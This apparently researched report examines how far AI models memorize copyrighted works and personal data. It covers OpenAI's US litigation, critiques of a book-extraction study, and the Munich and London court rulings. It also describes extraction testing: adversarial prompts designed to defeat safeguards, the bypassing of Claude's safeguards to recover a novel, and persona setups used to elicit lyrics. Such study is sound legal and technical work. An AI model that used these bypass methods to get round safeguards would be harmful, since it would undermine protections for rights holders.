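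Judge Stein had not ruled on the summary judgment motions by 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Because the sanctions motion was still pending when the parties filed in September, the publishers asked for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs against Microsoft but held back the equivalent request against OpenAI.

### Results when testers tried to elicit the text

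Conversation logs show what the chatbot does when hardly anyone is trying to obtain an article. Both sides also ran experiments in which testers did try to obtain articles. Early in the case, in February 2024, OpenAI accused the *Times* of using "deceptive prompts" and of feeding *Times* articles to the chatbot to make it continue them, The Verge reported. The company told the court, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products this way."

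That is a good reason not to use the results to estimate what customers see, but it does little to weaken them as evidence of what the model has retained, because supplying the opening of a text is the usual test for memorization.

OpenAI's expert ran two experiments of this general kind. In one, he submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and got no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. Because those outputs concern only 710 articles, the result leaves room for regurgitation of others. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* randomly chosen items has some property, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3/710, or about 0.4%. For 10.8 million works, the result is compatible with the same prompts drawing text from as many as 45,000 of them.

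In the other experiment, the expert submitted over 9,400 prompts about 19 articles, one from each outlet. The prompts were adversarial, meaning they were designed to defeat a model's safeguards. ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of the articles' text on average. This sample is too small to show how much the result varies across millions of articles.

Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis worked on a much larger scale, with more than 250 million prompts and access to non-public models. OpenAI emphasizes that they recovered some text from less than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, within that group, less than 4.4% of each work on average. If the articles are of similar length, the two limits together mean that the experts recovered at most about 0.11% of all the text:

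2.6% × 4.4% ≈ 0.11%

The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and the 2.6% upper limit in OpenAI's brief allows for partial copies of about 157,000 of them. The true number may be much smaller. The 4.4% average may also hide a wide range. In an 800-word article, 4.4% is about 35 words, or roughly one long sentence. Most of the affected articles could have yielded one sentence each, or a few could have yielded most of their text and the rest only scraps.

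| Share of what | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled ChatGPT conversations | 0.00012% | OpenAI's expert |
| Three publisher groups' works, with any text recovered | under 2.6% | Publishers' experts, as OpenAI reports them |
| Text of each affected work | under 4.4% on average | Publishers' experts, as OpenAI reports them |
| All text in those publishers' works | under about 0.11% | Calculated from the two limits above |
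| Training data of GPT-J | at least 1% | The 2022 study that Meta cited |
| Text of one Harry Potter novel | 4.0% from GPT-4.1, 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ahmed and colleagues |

OpenAI compares its 4.4% with a figure from the litigation over Google Books, a service that lets people search scanned books and read short snippets. According to PPC Land, experts for the authors in that case extracted 16% of a book's text, and the appeals court still found fair use. The comparison supports OpenAI's legal argument that a company can lawfully operate a tool from which people can extract some text. It doesn't help establish how much text a model stores, because Google kept complete digital copies of the books even though the experts extracted only 16%.

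### The 85–90% figure for books

Critics of the companies have published rates that are too high. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) set out to test the companies' assurances to courts and regulators that their models store no copies. They obtained their figure of up to 85–90% by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then testing them on copyrighted books outside the fine-tuning data. They called the result "compelling evidence that model weights store copies" and argued that it undermined recent fair use rulings. Cooper's critique appeared in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court.

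The dispute is mainly about what belongs in the numerator. The measure, which the paper calls book memorization coverage, is:

coverage = words of the book that fall within at least one match ÷ all words of the book

A match can be as short as five words and can fall anywhere in the book. If a phrase appears in a single output but occurs six times in the book, all six occurrences count as covered. Further attempts can increase coverage but never reduce it.

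The paper's results show that this measure can be high even when a model copies no long passages. The researchers tested three models on 81 books, for a total of 243 book-model pairs. Cooper found 24 pairs with coverage between 20% and 51% in which no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from its excerpt. Fine-tuning on invented stories raised GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest run of copied words stayed at 18.

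The prompts may also inflate the results. Liu and colleagues say they used "no actual book text", but in defining their measure they acknowledge that the summaries "often contain exact phrases from the source book". They tried to correct for this by discarding any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt. Cooper gives an example of why this is not enough. If the summary says that a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, the model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without ever having seen the book. The correction wouldn't catch that match, because the prompt contains no five-word stretch of it.

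Researchers can estimate the size of such errors with a negative control, which means running the same procedure on text the model never saw, such as novels published after its training ended. If the procedure gave 25% on those novels, a result of 30% on an older book would mean little, but 85% would still be striking. Liu and colleagues did not run a negative control, so we don't know how much of the 85–90% is due to such errors.

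The researchers did run other controls, which are the best argument in the paper's favour. Fine-tuning on one novelist's work raised the scores on books by more than 30 unrelated authors, and fine-tuning on invented stories raised them much less. The researchers conclude that training on real books reactivates memories from the models' original training. Cooper objects that these tests vary the fine-tuning data, whereas a negative control varies whether the model had seen the tested book. A model fine-tuned on real novels might just become better at turning a detailed summary into novelistic prose.

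Liu and colleagues also report that the three models memorized the same regions of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. Training on the same texts would produce this correlation, but so could giving all three models equally revealing summaries of the same excerpts, since a summary that includes more of the original wording would raise every model's score.

The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuned models reproduce some passages of hundreds of words, but not the paper's broader claim that they reproduce most of a book. The longest passage in a single output was about 460 words, which neither coincidence nor a leaky summary can explain. Cooper considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorization in commercial models.

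The paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the originals is weaker still. The matched fragments are scattered through other text and may be out of order, so a reader would need the book itself to assemble them. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 or more in fees, which is roughly $140 for each of the 81 books and far more than the price of a paperback.

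### Which rate answers which question

The share of conversations is the right measure of what users encounter, and so of whether people are reading articles through ChatGPT instead of on the publishers' sites. Some lawyers think fair use should also depend on it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which supports neither side in the OpenAI litigation, argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, 24 matches in 20 million conversations matter more than anything experts can extract with 250 million prompts.

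The same figure is almost useless for deciding whether a model's weights contain a particular work, because millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets add to the denominator without testing the weights for *1984*. The relevant measure is the share of the work that the best available method can recover, minus what the same method appears to recover from text the model wasn't trained on. This share is a minimum, since a better method may recover more. It also doesn't measure how often customers see the text, so the extraction of a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't show that anybody has used the model to avoid buying the book.

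Neither question can be answered with an average over the whole training set, such as the one percent Meta cited. Andreessen Horowitz's "extremely small" rates have the same weakness if they refer to training data as a whole.

OpenAI's "rare bug" is easier to defend. The *Times* had complained about what ChatGPT produced for users, so readers of the January 2024 post would naturally have taken "rare" to refer to ordinary use. The figures that emerged in 2026, including those from the publishers' own experts, support the claim in that sense. But OpenAI gave the public no rate at the time, and six weeks earlier Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that certain prompts made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate, as Rijo recounts. Whether OpenAI had good grounds for calling the bug rare depends largely on what its internal searches had found by then.

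## Whether a model is a copy of a work: the Munich and London judgments

In November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether an AI model can be a copy of works it trained on. On 4 November the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. On 11 November a regional court in Munich held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine German song lyrics. Lemley and Cooper observe that until then courts and litigants had argued about training and outputs and had paid little attention to the model itself.

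### Nine song lyrics in Munich

The claimant in Munich was GEMA, a society that licenses music for German songwriters and publishers. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Neither side disputed that the training data contained the lyrics of the nine songs at issue, which include Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and the children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were and how its chorus went. Without searching the web, the chatbot replied with altered versions of all nine lyrics.

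OpenAI gave the court much the same explanation it had given the US Copyright Office in 2023. It argued that its models store no specific training data, and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. It said nobody could identify a set of data in the weights that embodied a lyric, whereas with every earlier technology such a set existed, even if only in fragments. It added that the probabilities linking one word to the next do not exist in the model, and arise only when it processes a user's prompt.

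Both technical points are largely correct. Researchers can't generally locate a text in a model's weights, and a model does compute its probabilities afresh for each prompt. But the weights determine those probabilities. A question that names "Über den Wolken" contains none of the verses, so if the verses come back, the information must have come from the weights. The court held that a text can be fixed in a model even when it is broken up across parameters and nobody can isolate it. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the law firm CMS's account of the ruling, it was enough that the model could reproduce the lyrics in recognizable form.

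OpenAI also challenged the evidence, accusing GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying prompts several times and by using customized versions of the chatbot set up as "experts" on song lyrics. According to the setup text, the chatbot knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. This may have made the chatbot more likely to answer, but the setup text contained no lyrics.

Repeated attempts matter little when a match is long, because even in a thousand attempts a model would have almost no chance of producing a particular 50-token passage it had never seen. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics.

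A better objection is that the chatbot's outputs altered the lyrics. OpenAI called nearly all the outputs hallucinations, meaning text the model had made up, and said that for two songs, "Männer" and "36 Grad", the chatbot had produced only fragments. A loose paraphrase would be much weaker evidence of retention than an exact match, because it could more easily arise by coincidence. The court found that the lyrics remained recognizable despite the additions. This supports a finding that the models had retained substantial parts of them, though probably not equally for all nine songs.

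GEMA made the stronger claim that the models had memorized the lyrics completely and without changes, and that every error came from the random element in how a chatbot chooses tokens. It argued that the chatbots worked like a database for memorized text. Altered outputs can't establish complete memorization, because a model that had retained most of a song and filled the gaps with plausible words would produce the same result.

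In its defence, OpenAI admitted that it could not entirely prevent its models from generating training text, because nobody can reverse training and current research offers no way to make a model "unlearn" particular content. If the weights held nothing specific to a song, it is hard to see what a model would have to unlearn. OpenAI could reply that the model can generate the song without storing its text, but that distinction makes little difference to a court deciding whether the song can be reproduced from the model.

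GEMA also used two of the industry's earlier reassurances in its arguments. Meta had told the US Copyright Office that a model's memorization rate was about one percent, as a sign that the problem was small, but GEMA cited a rate of at least one percent as evidence that it was large. OpenAI had called memorization a "rare bug". When OpenAI argued that songwriters who put lyrics online had implicitly consented to such uses, GEMA replied that nobody consents to a fault that the company considers rare. The court agreed that rights holders did not have to expect their lyrics to be memorized, and according to CMS it relied partly on OpenAI's "rare bug" description.

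The question of storage also affected OpenAI's main legal defence. EU law allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to carry out text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends. That exception would suit training well if training extracted only patterns. The court decided that the parameters contained the lyrics themselves as well as information about them, so the copying went beyond preparation for analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as still permitting training under the exception, provided that the model does not memorize the works.

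The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose its related revenue and to pay damages in an amount still to be determined. It rejected GEMA's claim that the garbled versions violated the songwriters' personal rights. OpenAI had warned that a ban on copies stored in the model would force it to shut down its service in Germany.

### Stability AI's two descriptions of its model

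Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, has described its models in two incompatible ways. Its public position on copyright was "Models learn behaviors, they do not store works." In 2022, its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had boasted that Stable Diffusion's two-gigabyte file could re-create any of its training images.

In August 2024 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, allowed a group of artists to proceed with claims that Stable Diffusion itself infringed their copyright. He cited Mostaque's overclaim, which probably served to impress investors and customers, as one reason the artists' theory was plausible. The decision settled only that the claims could go forward.

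*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, published in January 2023, reports an experiment that can be compared with both descriptions. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a caption, and different noise normally leads to a different picture. The researchers generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million altogether, and looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same picture. They then compared those pictures with the training images.

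They recovered 94 images by a strict numerical measure of similarity. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

109 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 0.031%, or one image in about 3,200

The rate for ordinary images is probably much lower, since the researchers chose the most duplicated ones and repetition makes memorization more likely. They also tried 10,000 of the most unusual images in the training data and recovered none. But 109 is a minimum, because the search used one method and the original captions, and it could not detect an image that the model would reproduce only once in several thousand attempts.

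"They do not store works" is therefore accurate for nearly every image but false as a general rule. Stability could have said that its models store very few works, which the experiment supports. Mostaque's claim that the file could re-create any of the images was much further from the truth, because the researchers recovered only about one in 3,200 even of the images most likely to be recovered.

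### Why the London court found no copy

SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty abandoned two of its claims during the London proceedings, one about the training and development of Stable Diffusion and the other a copyright claim about the images it generates. Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which in UK law covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that somebody else has made. Stability had trained the model abroad and made it available in Britain, so Getty argued that the model was an imported infringing copy.

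Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it. Training involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. On Getty's argument, it did not matter whether any photograph remained in the model, and Getty did not try to prove that the weights contained them.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, so it did not matter that Stability distributed the model as a download. But an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, she reasoned that the weights were the product of statistical patterns learned in training, and that the copying during training did not turn them into a copy.

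This is a persuasive answer to Getty's argument. A critic who photocopies a novel without permission to write a review may infringe copyright, but the review is not a copy of the novel. The answer is less persuasive as a general description of AI models, because a pattern in the weights can be specific enough to reproduce a work. The judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's works, and nobody had given her evidence that it did. Her finding neither conflicts with the 109 recovered images nor vindicates Stability's claim that models store no works.

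The technical evidence before the court included a comparison of sizes. A large image collection behind Stable Diffusion takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. As with language models, the comparison rules out a copy of the whole collection but not of individual pictures. Even if each of the 109 recovered images needed 100 kilobytes, about the size of a modest JPEG, all of them together would fill only 0.3% of the file:

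109 × 100 kilobytes ≈ 11 megabytes, out of 3,440

The trial also produced evidence that Stable Diffusion had retained the watermarks of Getty and its subsidiary iStock. Early versions sometimes reproduced them in generated pictures, and the judge found limited trade mark infringement. The watermarks had appeared on a great many training images, each with a different photograph beneath, so the model had far more examples of the watermarks to learn from than of any one photograph.

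### Law, evidence or type of model

The two rulings differ in more than their outcomes, although commentators often present them as opposite answers to the same question.

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Getty's photographs |
| Claimant's argument | The weights contain the lyrics | Making the model involved copying |
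| Evidence from outputs | Recognizable lyrics in reply to plain questions | No copyright claim about outputs by the end of the trial |
| Decision | The models contain copies | The model is not an infringing copy |

The courts reached different conclusions mostly because they saw different evidence. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* describes what each court learned about prompting as perhaps the most significant difference, and MediaLaws also warns against treating the decisions as simple opposites. GEMA showed the Munich judges that the model could output the lyrics, while the London judge saw no comparable demonstration. If GEMA had argued only that OpenAI copied the lyrics during training, the Munich court would have had no basis for finding them in the weights.

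Differences in the law contributed less to the different outcomes. Mondaq notes that German and UK law have different concepts of reproduction, and secondary infringement is a narrower route than the one GEMA took. The Munich court applied an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect and partial reproduction. But the UK's copyright statute also defines copying broadly, to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". A British judge who saw a model reproduce "Über den Wolken" in answer to a simple question could well conclude that it stored the song. The London judgment doesn't rule this out, because the court based its decision on the absence of any stored copy.

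The type of model affects how likely such evidence is to exist. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and a text of 2,000 characters takes up only about two kilobytes, far less than a photograph. A language model therefore has more chances to memorize a famous song than an image model has to memorize a typical agency photograph, and needs less capacity to do it. Image models do memorize some images, however, and Getty might have had a stronger case if it could have shown that one of its widely republished photographs was among the rare ones that Stable Diffusion reproduces.

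Some lawyers think the Munich court got the law wrong, whatever the evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that a trained model is "a compressed statistical representation" and that nobody can open it and read a song. The same is true of an MP3 file, which copyright law still treats as a copy. Wolters Kluwer argues more convincingly that a chatbot is a neutral tool and that a user who coaxes a protected text out of it should bear the primary blame. This argument would fit the elaborate procedures researchers use to extract books from models better than it fits GEMA's questions. The Munich court accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but held that simple prompts do not shift it.

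Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the idea of reproduction too far by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as infringement. Wyczik would recognize a copy only where people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. This limit is sensible, but it might not have helped OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is a normal use of it.

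### Lemley and Cooper's test

No US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper predict that when one does, it will find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

Lemley and Cooper start from the fact that a generative model's output varies. A DVD plays the same film every time, so its contents are not in doubt. A language model may produce a passage on every second attempt, once in a thousand, or practically never. Whether information that may or may not yield a work counts as a copy of it is a new question for copyright law. Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful, so they expect judges to look at what a model does in practice.

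If a model gives a passage probability *p*, someone who repeats the same prompt will need 1/*p* attempts on average to obtain it:

| Probability of the passage | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion |

For a 50-token passage, all three probabilities are far higher than any that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to prose it had never seen, so the passage would count as memorized in each case. But under Lemley and Cooper's test, a court would presumably find a copy if the probability were one in two, and no copy if it were one in a trillion. The middle case is debatable because a program can quickly make a thousand attempts, but few readers would make that many.

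The test can accommodate both European judgments. GEMA obtained lyrics by asking for them, while Getty did not show that anyone could easily obtain its photographs. The test would also make a company's denial easier to check, because a company can measure how hard it is to extract a given book even though nobody can list everything in a model's weights.

The word "straightforward" is the weak point. Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass any safeguards. They extracted nearly all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards and at about fifty times the cost. A court could reasonably call only the Gemini extraction straightforward, although Claude yielded more of the book. A better extraction method could later make a model count as a copy without any change to its weights, and a new filter could have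 the opposite effect if courts judge the product as customers receive it.

Lemley and Cooper say the test is the most likely outcome under current law but call it unsatisfying as policy. The test is more favourable to developers than a rule that treated all memorized text as a copy. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in court, says he had no clients as of July 2026.

If US courts adopt the test, a developer could be legally correct in saying "our model contains no copy of this book" even if the model's weights encode the book. Telling the public this without explaining that "copy" has a special legal meaning would still mislead people about what the model contains.

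### The appeals and the Court of Justice

Neither judgment is final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, described OpenAI's case as still under appeal on 31 July 2026. The appeal is before Munich's Higher Regional Court. In the meantime GEMA can enforce each of the two bans if it provides security of €200,000.

In a 2026 ruling that is also not final, the same Munich court extended its reasoning to music and decided largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI model generates songs. Suno, like OpenAI, accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. Conventus Law reports that the court counted only suggestive or evaluative prompts as steering. Repeating an identical prompt did not count, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. The court accepted a single matching output per work as sufficient. It declined to appoint an expert because Suno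 had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation for the matches, so a developer that wants to deny storage in Munich will now need to explain where the output came from.

The Court of Appeal in London was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because Getty dropped its claim about training, the appeal can't settle whether training a model on copyrighted works in the UK is lawful. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might show nothing about what Stable Diffusion contains, because Getty's argument doesn't depend on the weights holding any photographs.

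The Court of Justice in Luxembourg could issue a ruling for the whole EU in a dispute between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google over the chatbot Gemini. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court said this case would clarify how to interpret EU copyright law. The case may not do so, because on 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court's judges, recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. Most of the dispute concerns articles that the chatbot fetches from the web while answering, and these are not evidence of what its weights contain.

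Szpunar nevertheless gave a view on training, but warned that some of his remarks on such hypothetical matters were provisional. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining generally covers training, as long as the developer has lawful access to the works and avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. This view favours developers more than the Munich judgment does. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when EconoTimes published *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) that day. If the judges follow the opinion, they can decide the case without saying whether a model's weights contain copies.

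## Whether models store personal data: the Hamburg and European regulators' answers

Copyright protects an author's wording, so the Munich and London courts had to decide whether a model held particular works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data however it is worded, and defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives that person rights to see the data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. A model may still hold personal data if it can supply somebody's date of birth, even if it can't recite a line of any biography.

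The strongest denial that models store personal data came from a German state regulator. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, holds that "no personal data is stored in LLMs" (large language models).

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The paper considers the model alone, apart from the filters, search tools and interface that turn it into a chatbot. Software first splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. These tokens are not specific to her, since "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen", the German for "personal" in "personal data". Training then sets numbers that represent how the tokens relate to each other. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" may be more probable than "he",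 which would make "Mühe" (effort). The commissioner treats this as a pattern of the German language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller, whose name appears nowhere in the model.

The paper's legal argument builds on that description. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because each is linked to a particular person. The paper argues that tokens and the relationships between them have no such link, so it doesn't matter what means anyone has to search the model.

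Extraction experiments are the obvious objection. The paper argues that a model's output may match someone's details by coincidence, and that the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks, according to the paper, need expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the paper says this covered 25 million queries and not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

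If the argument is right, a company does not process personal data merely by keeping a language model on its server. People could demand access, correction or deletion for what users type into a chatbot and what it answers, but not for the model. A business could also lawfully use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had reasoned similarly in October 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

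The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The letters of the alphabet carry no information about Mia Müller either, but a police file written in them can. The answer depends on whether the model's parameters make a particular arrangement of tokens more likely when she is the subject.

The example of "Mü" and "ller" also makes a model look simpler than it is. A model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, not just from the neighbouring token. The paper locates what a model has learned in its "embeddings", a term that usually means the list of numbers representing each token as it enters the model. In Llama 3.1 70B those lists are a small part of the whole:

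128,256 tokens × 8,192 numbers each ≈ 1.05 billion, or 1.5% of 70 billion parameters

Most of the other parameters are in the layers that combine information from many tokens, and researchers looking for stored facts have found them mainly there.

### How a model can hold a fact without a sentence

Suppose someone gives a model the words "Angela Merkel was born on" and it assigns a probability of 90% to 17 July 1954. A century has about 36,500 days, so a blind guess would have a chance of 1 in 36,500. The information that the model has supplied about Merkel is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

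log₂(0.9 × 36,500) ≈ 15 bits

The prompt contained only Merkel's name, so those bits came from the weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, they would take up about four parameters' worth of capacity. The model can give the date without a sentence about Merkel in its weights, as long as the weights turn her name into a high probability for that date however the user phrases the question.

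VISCHER, a Swiss law firm, rejects the Hamburg thesis. Its example is a question that names no one, "Who is the head of the Swiss data protection authority?" If a chatbot answers correctly without searching the web, the link between the office and the person must come from the model. VISCHER regards the prompt as the key to identifying someone, and would decide for each application whether anybody is reasonably likely to use such a prompt.

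In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed that a language model can memorize a sentence without being able to answer questions about the facts in it. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions about half of those people, then asked about the other half. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could recite it but got most of the questions wrong. Models that had seen several wordings answered nearly all the questions correctly, so they had learned the facts in a form that didn't depend on any one sentence.

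A year earlier Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues had tried to find where a model holds such facts. They gave a version of GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the numbers representing the subject, so that the model lost the answer. Then they restored its internal activity piece by piece to see which piece brought "Seattle" back. The decisive pieces were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers treated part of one such layer as a lookup table, in which the weights *W* turn a pattern *k*, produced by the name, into a pattern *v*, which carries facts about the subject:

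W × k ≈ v

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes a small change to one of a model's weight matrices that gives one name a new output vector and changes the outputs for other names as little as possible. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the prompt was worded differently.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where this tracing located a fact was a poor guide to where editing worked best. The same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that models can often state a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. A model may therefore output a person's data in answer to a question about someone else, but not when she asks about herself.

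These results contradict two technical claims in the Hamburg Commissioner's paper: that training removes "references to specific individuals", and that a model's parameters "cannot be specifically adjusted without risking the model's overall functionality". The paper supports the second claim with an experiment in which Anthropic amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its chatbot talked about little else. But Anthropic had deliberately turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, and a feature for one bridge is too specific to be a general pattern of language. The commissioner was partly right about the second claim, because large numbers of edits do degrade a model.

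The paper is more convincing when read narrowly. A model has no separate record for each person, and nobody is likely to recover anything about most private individuals, who appear rarely or never in the training data. The commissioner also warned that the legal meaning of "personal data" differs from the everyday one. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) gave readers a broader message, reporting a "controversial" finding that models "don't memorize personal information like names and birth dates".

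The legal thesis was arguable in July 2024, since the Court of Justice had not ruled on language models, but it was an overclaim as a general description of what models contain. The paper cites the GPT-2 study, which had recovered people's contact details three years earlier. Anyone can also get Merkel's date of birth from a chatbot by asking for it, without mounting an attack.

### What OpenAI told its users

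OpenAI's statements to users about personal data have generally been more cautious than the Hamburg paper. Its *Privacy policy* (2023) invited people to report false statements about themselves but warned that OpenAI might be unable to correct some of them. People could then ask the company to remove their information from ChatGPT's output. This candid admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model holds no information about anyone.

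In April 2025, OpenAI wrote on its help page about how it develops its models that "we do not intentionally collect personal information for the purpose of training our models". That was a generous description, since OpenAI had deliberately collected large parts of the public web and acknowledged on the same page that much online content is about people. By July 2026, it had replaced the sentence with a claim that is easier to defend, that it takes steps to reduce the processing of personal information.

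Both versions say that models keep no copies of their training data, but also that ChatGPT may give personal information about people whose details appear many times online, such as public figures. These statements are compatible, because a model can give Merkel's date of birth without containing a copy of any text that mentions it. But someone who reads the page because of a privacy concern could easily take "no copies" to mean that the model holds nothing about them.

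Shorter texts give the same impression. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases" on one page and writes on another that they "are built to learn about the world, not about private individuals". The second quotation describes what the company intends, and the models may still learn about private individuals.

OpenAI (2025) was more precise in an August 2025 overview of its safeguards. It described removing duplicates "to reduce the chance of the model learning information about private individuals" and using a tool to mask personal details before training. These measures are sensible because they act before anything reaches the weights. The wording is also suitably modest, because OpenAI promises only to reduce the chance of such learning, not to eliminate it.

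### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, answered that they are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it.

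Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it: the probability that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, and the probability that somebody obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so they may demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access.

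The words "every person" make the test strict. If the training data covers 100 million people and the model reveals data about one in a million of them, the average rate is tiny, but the model still fails the test for 100 people. A model also fails if it gives Merkel's date of birth to anyone who asks.

The developer has to supply evidence for a claim of anonymity, such as records of who tested the model, how, and with what results. The EDPB notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the test covered. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

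The opinion rejects a general rule of the kind Hamburg proposed, but it doesn't declare that any particular model contains personal data, and it lets a developer prove that its model is anonymous. It also differs from Hamburg on unlawful training. If personal data remains in a model, a business using the model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. Regulators take that check into account and judge case by case how far unlawful training affects the model's later use. If the model has been shown to be anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect that use.

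Later official texts have moved closer to the EDPB's position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025 by stating that models can reproduce personal information from their training data "verbatim and meaningfully".

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, is preparing guidelines under its data protection treaty, Convention 108. The treaty's committee endorsed an expert report on language models in June 2025 (Council of Europe, *Committee of Convention 108*, 2025). The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, list memorization, extraction and the generation of inaccurate personal data as risks of the model itself, separate from the risks of the product around it. The draft also warns that people may be unable to exercise their rights because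 they can't tell whether or how a system has processed their data. PPC Land reported that the committee aimed to adopt the guidelines in November 2026.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's €15 million fine on OpenAI. According to PPC Land, the court held that the case should have passed to the Irish regulator, so the ruling did not decide what models store.

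### A false murder conviction

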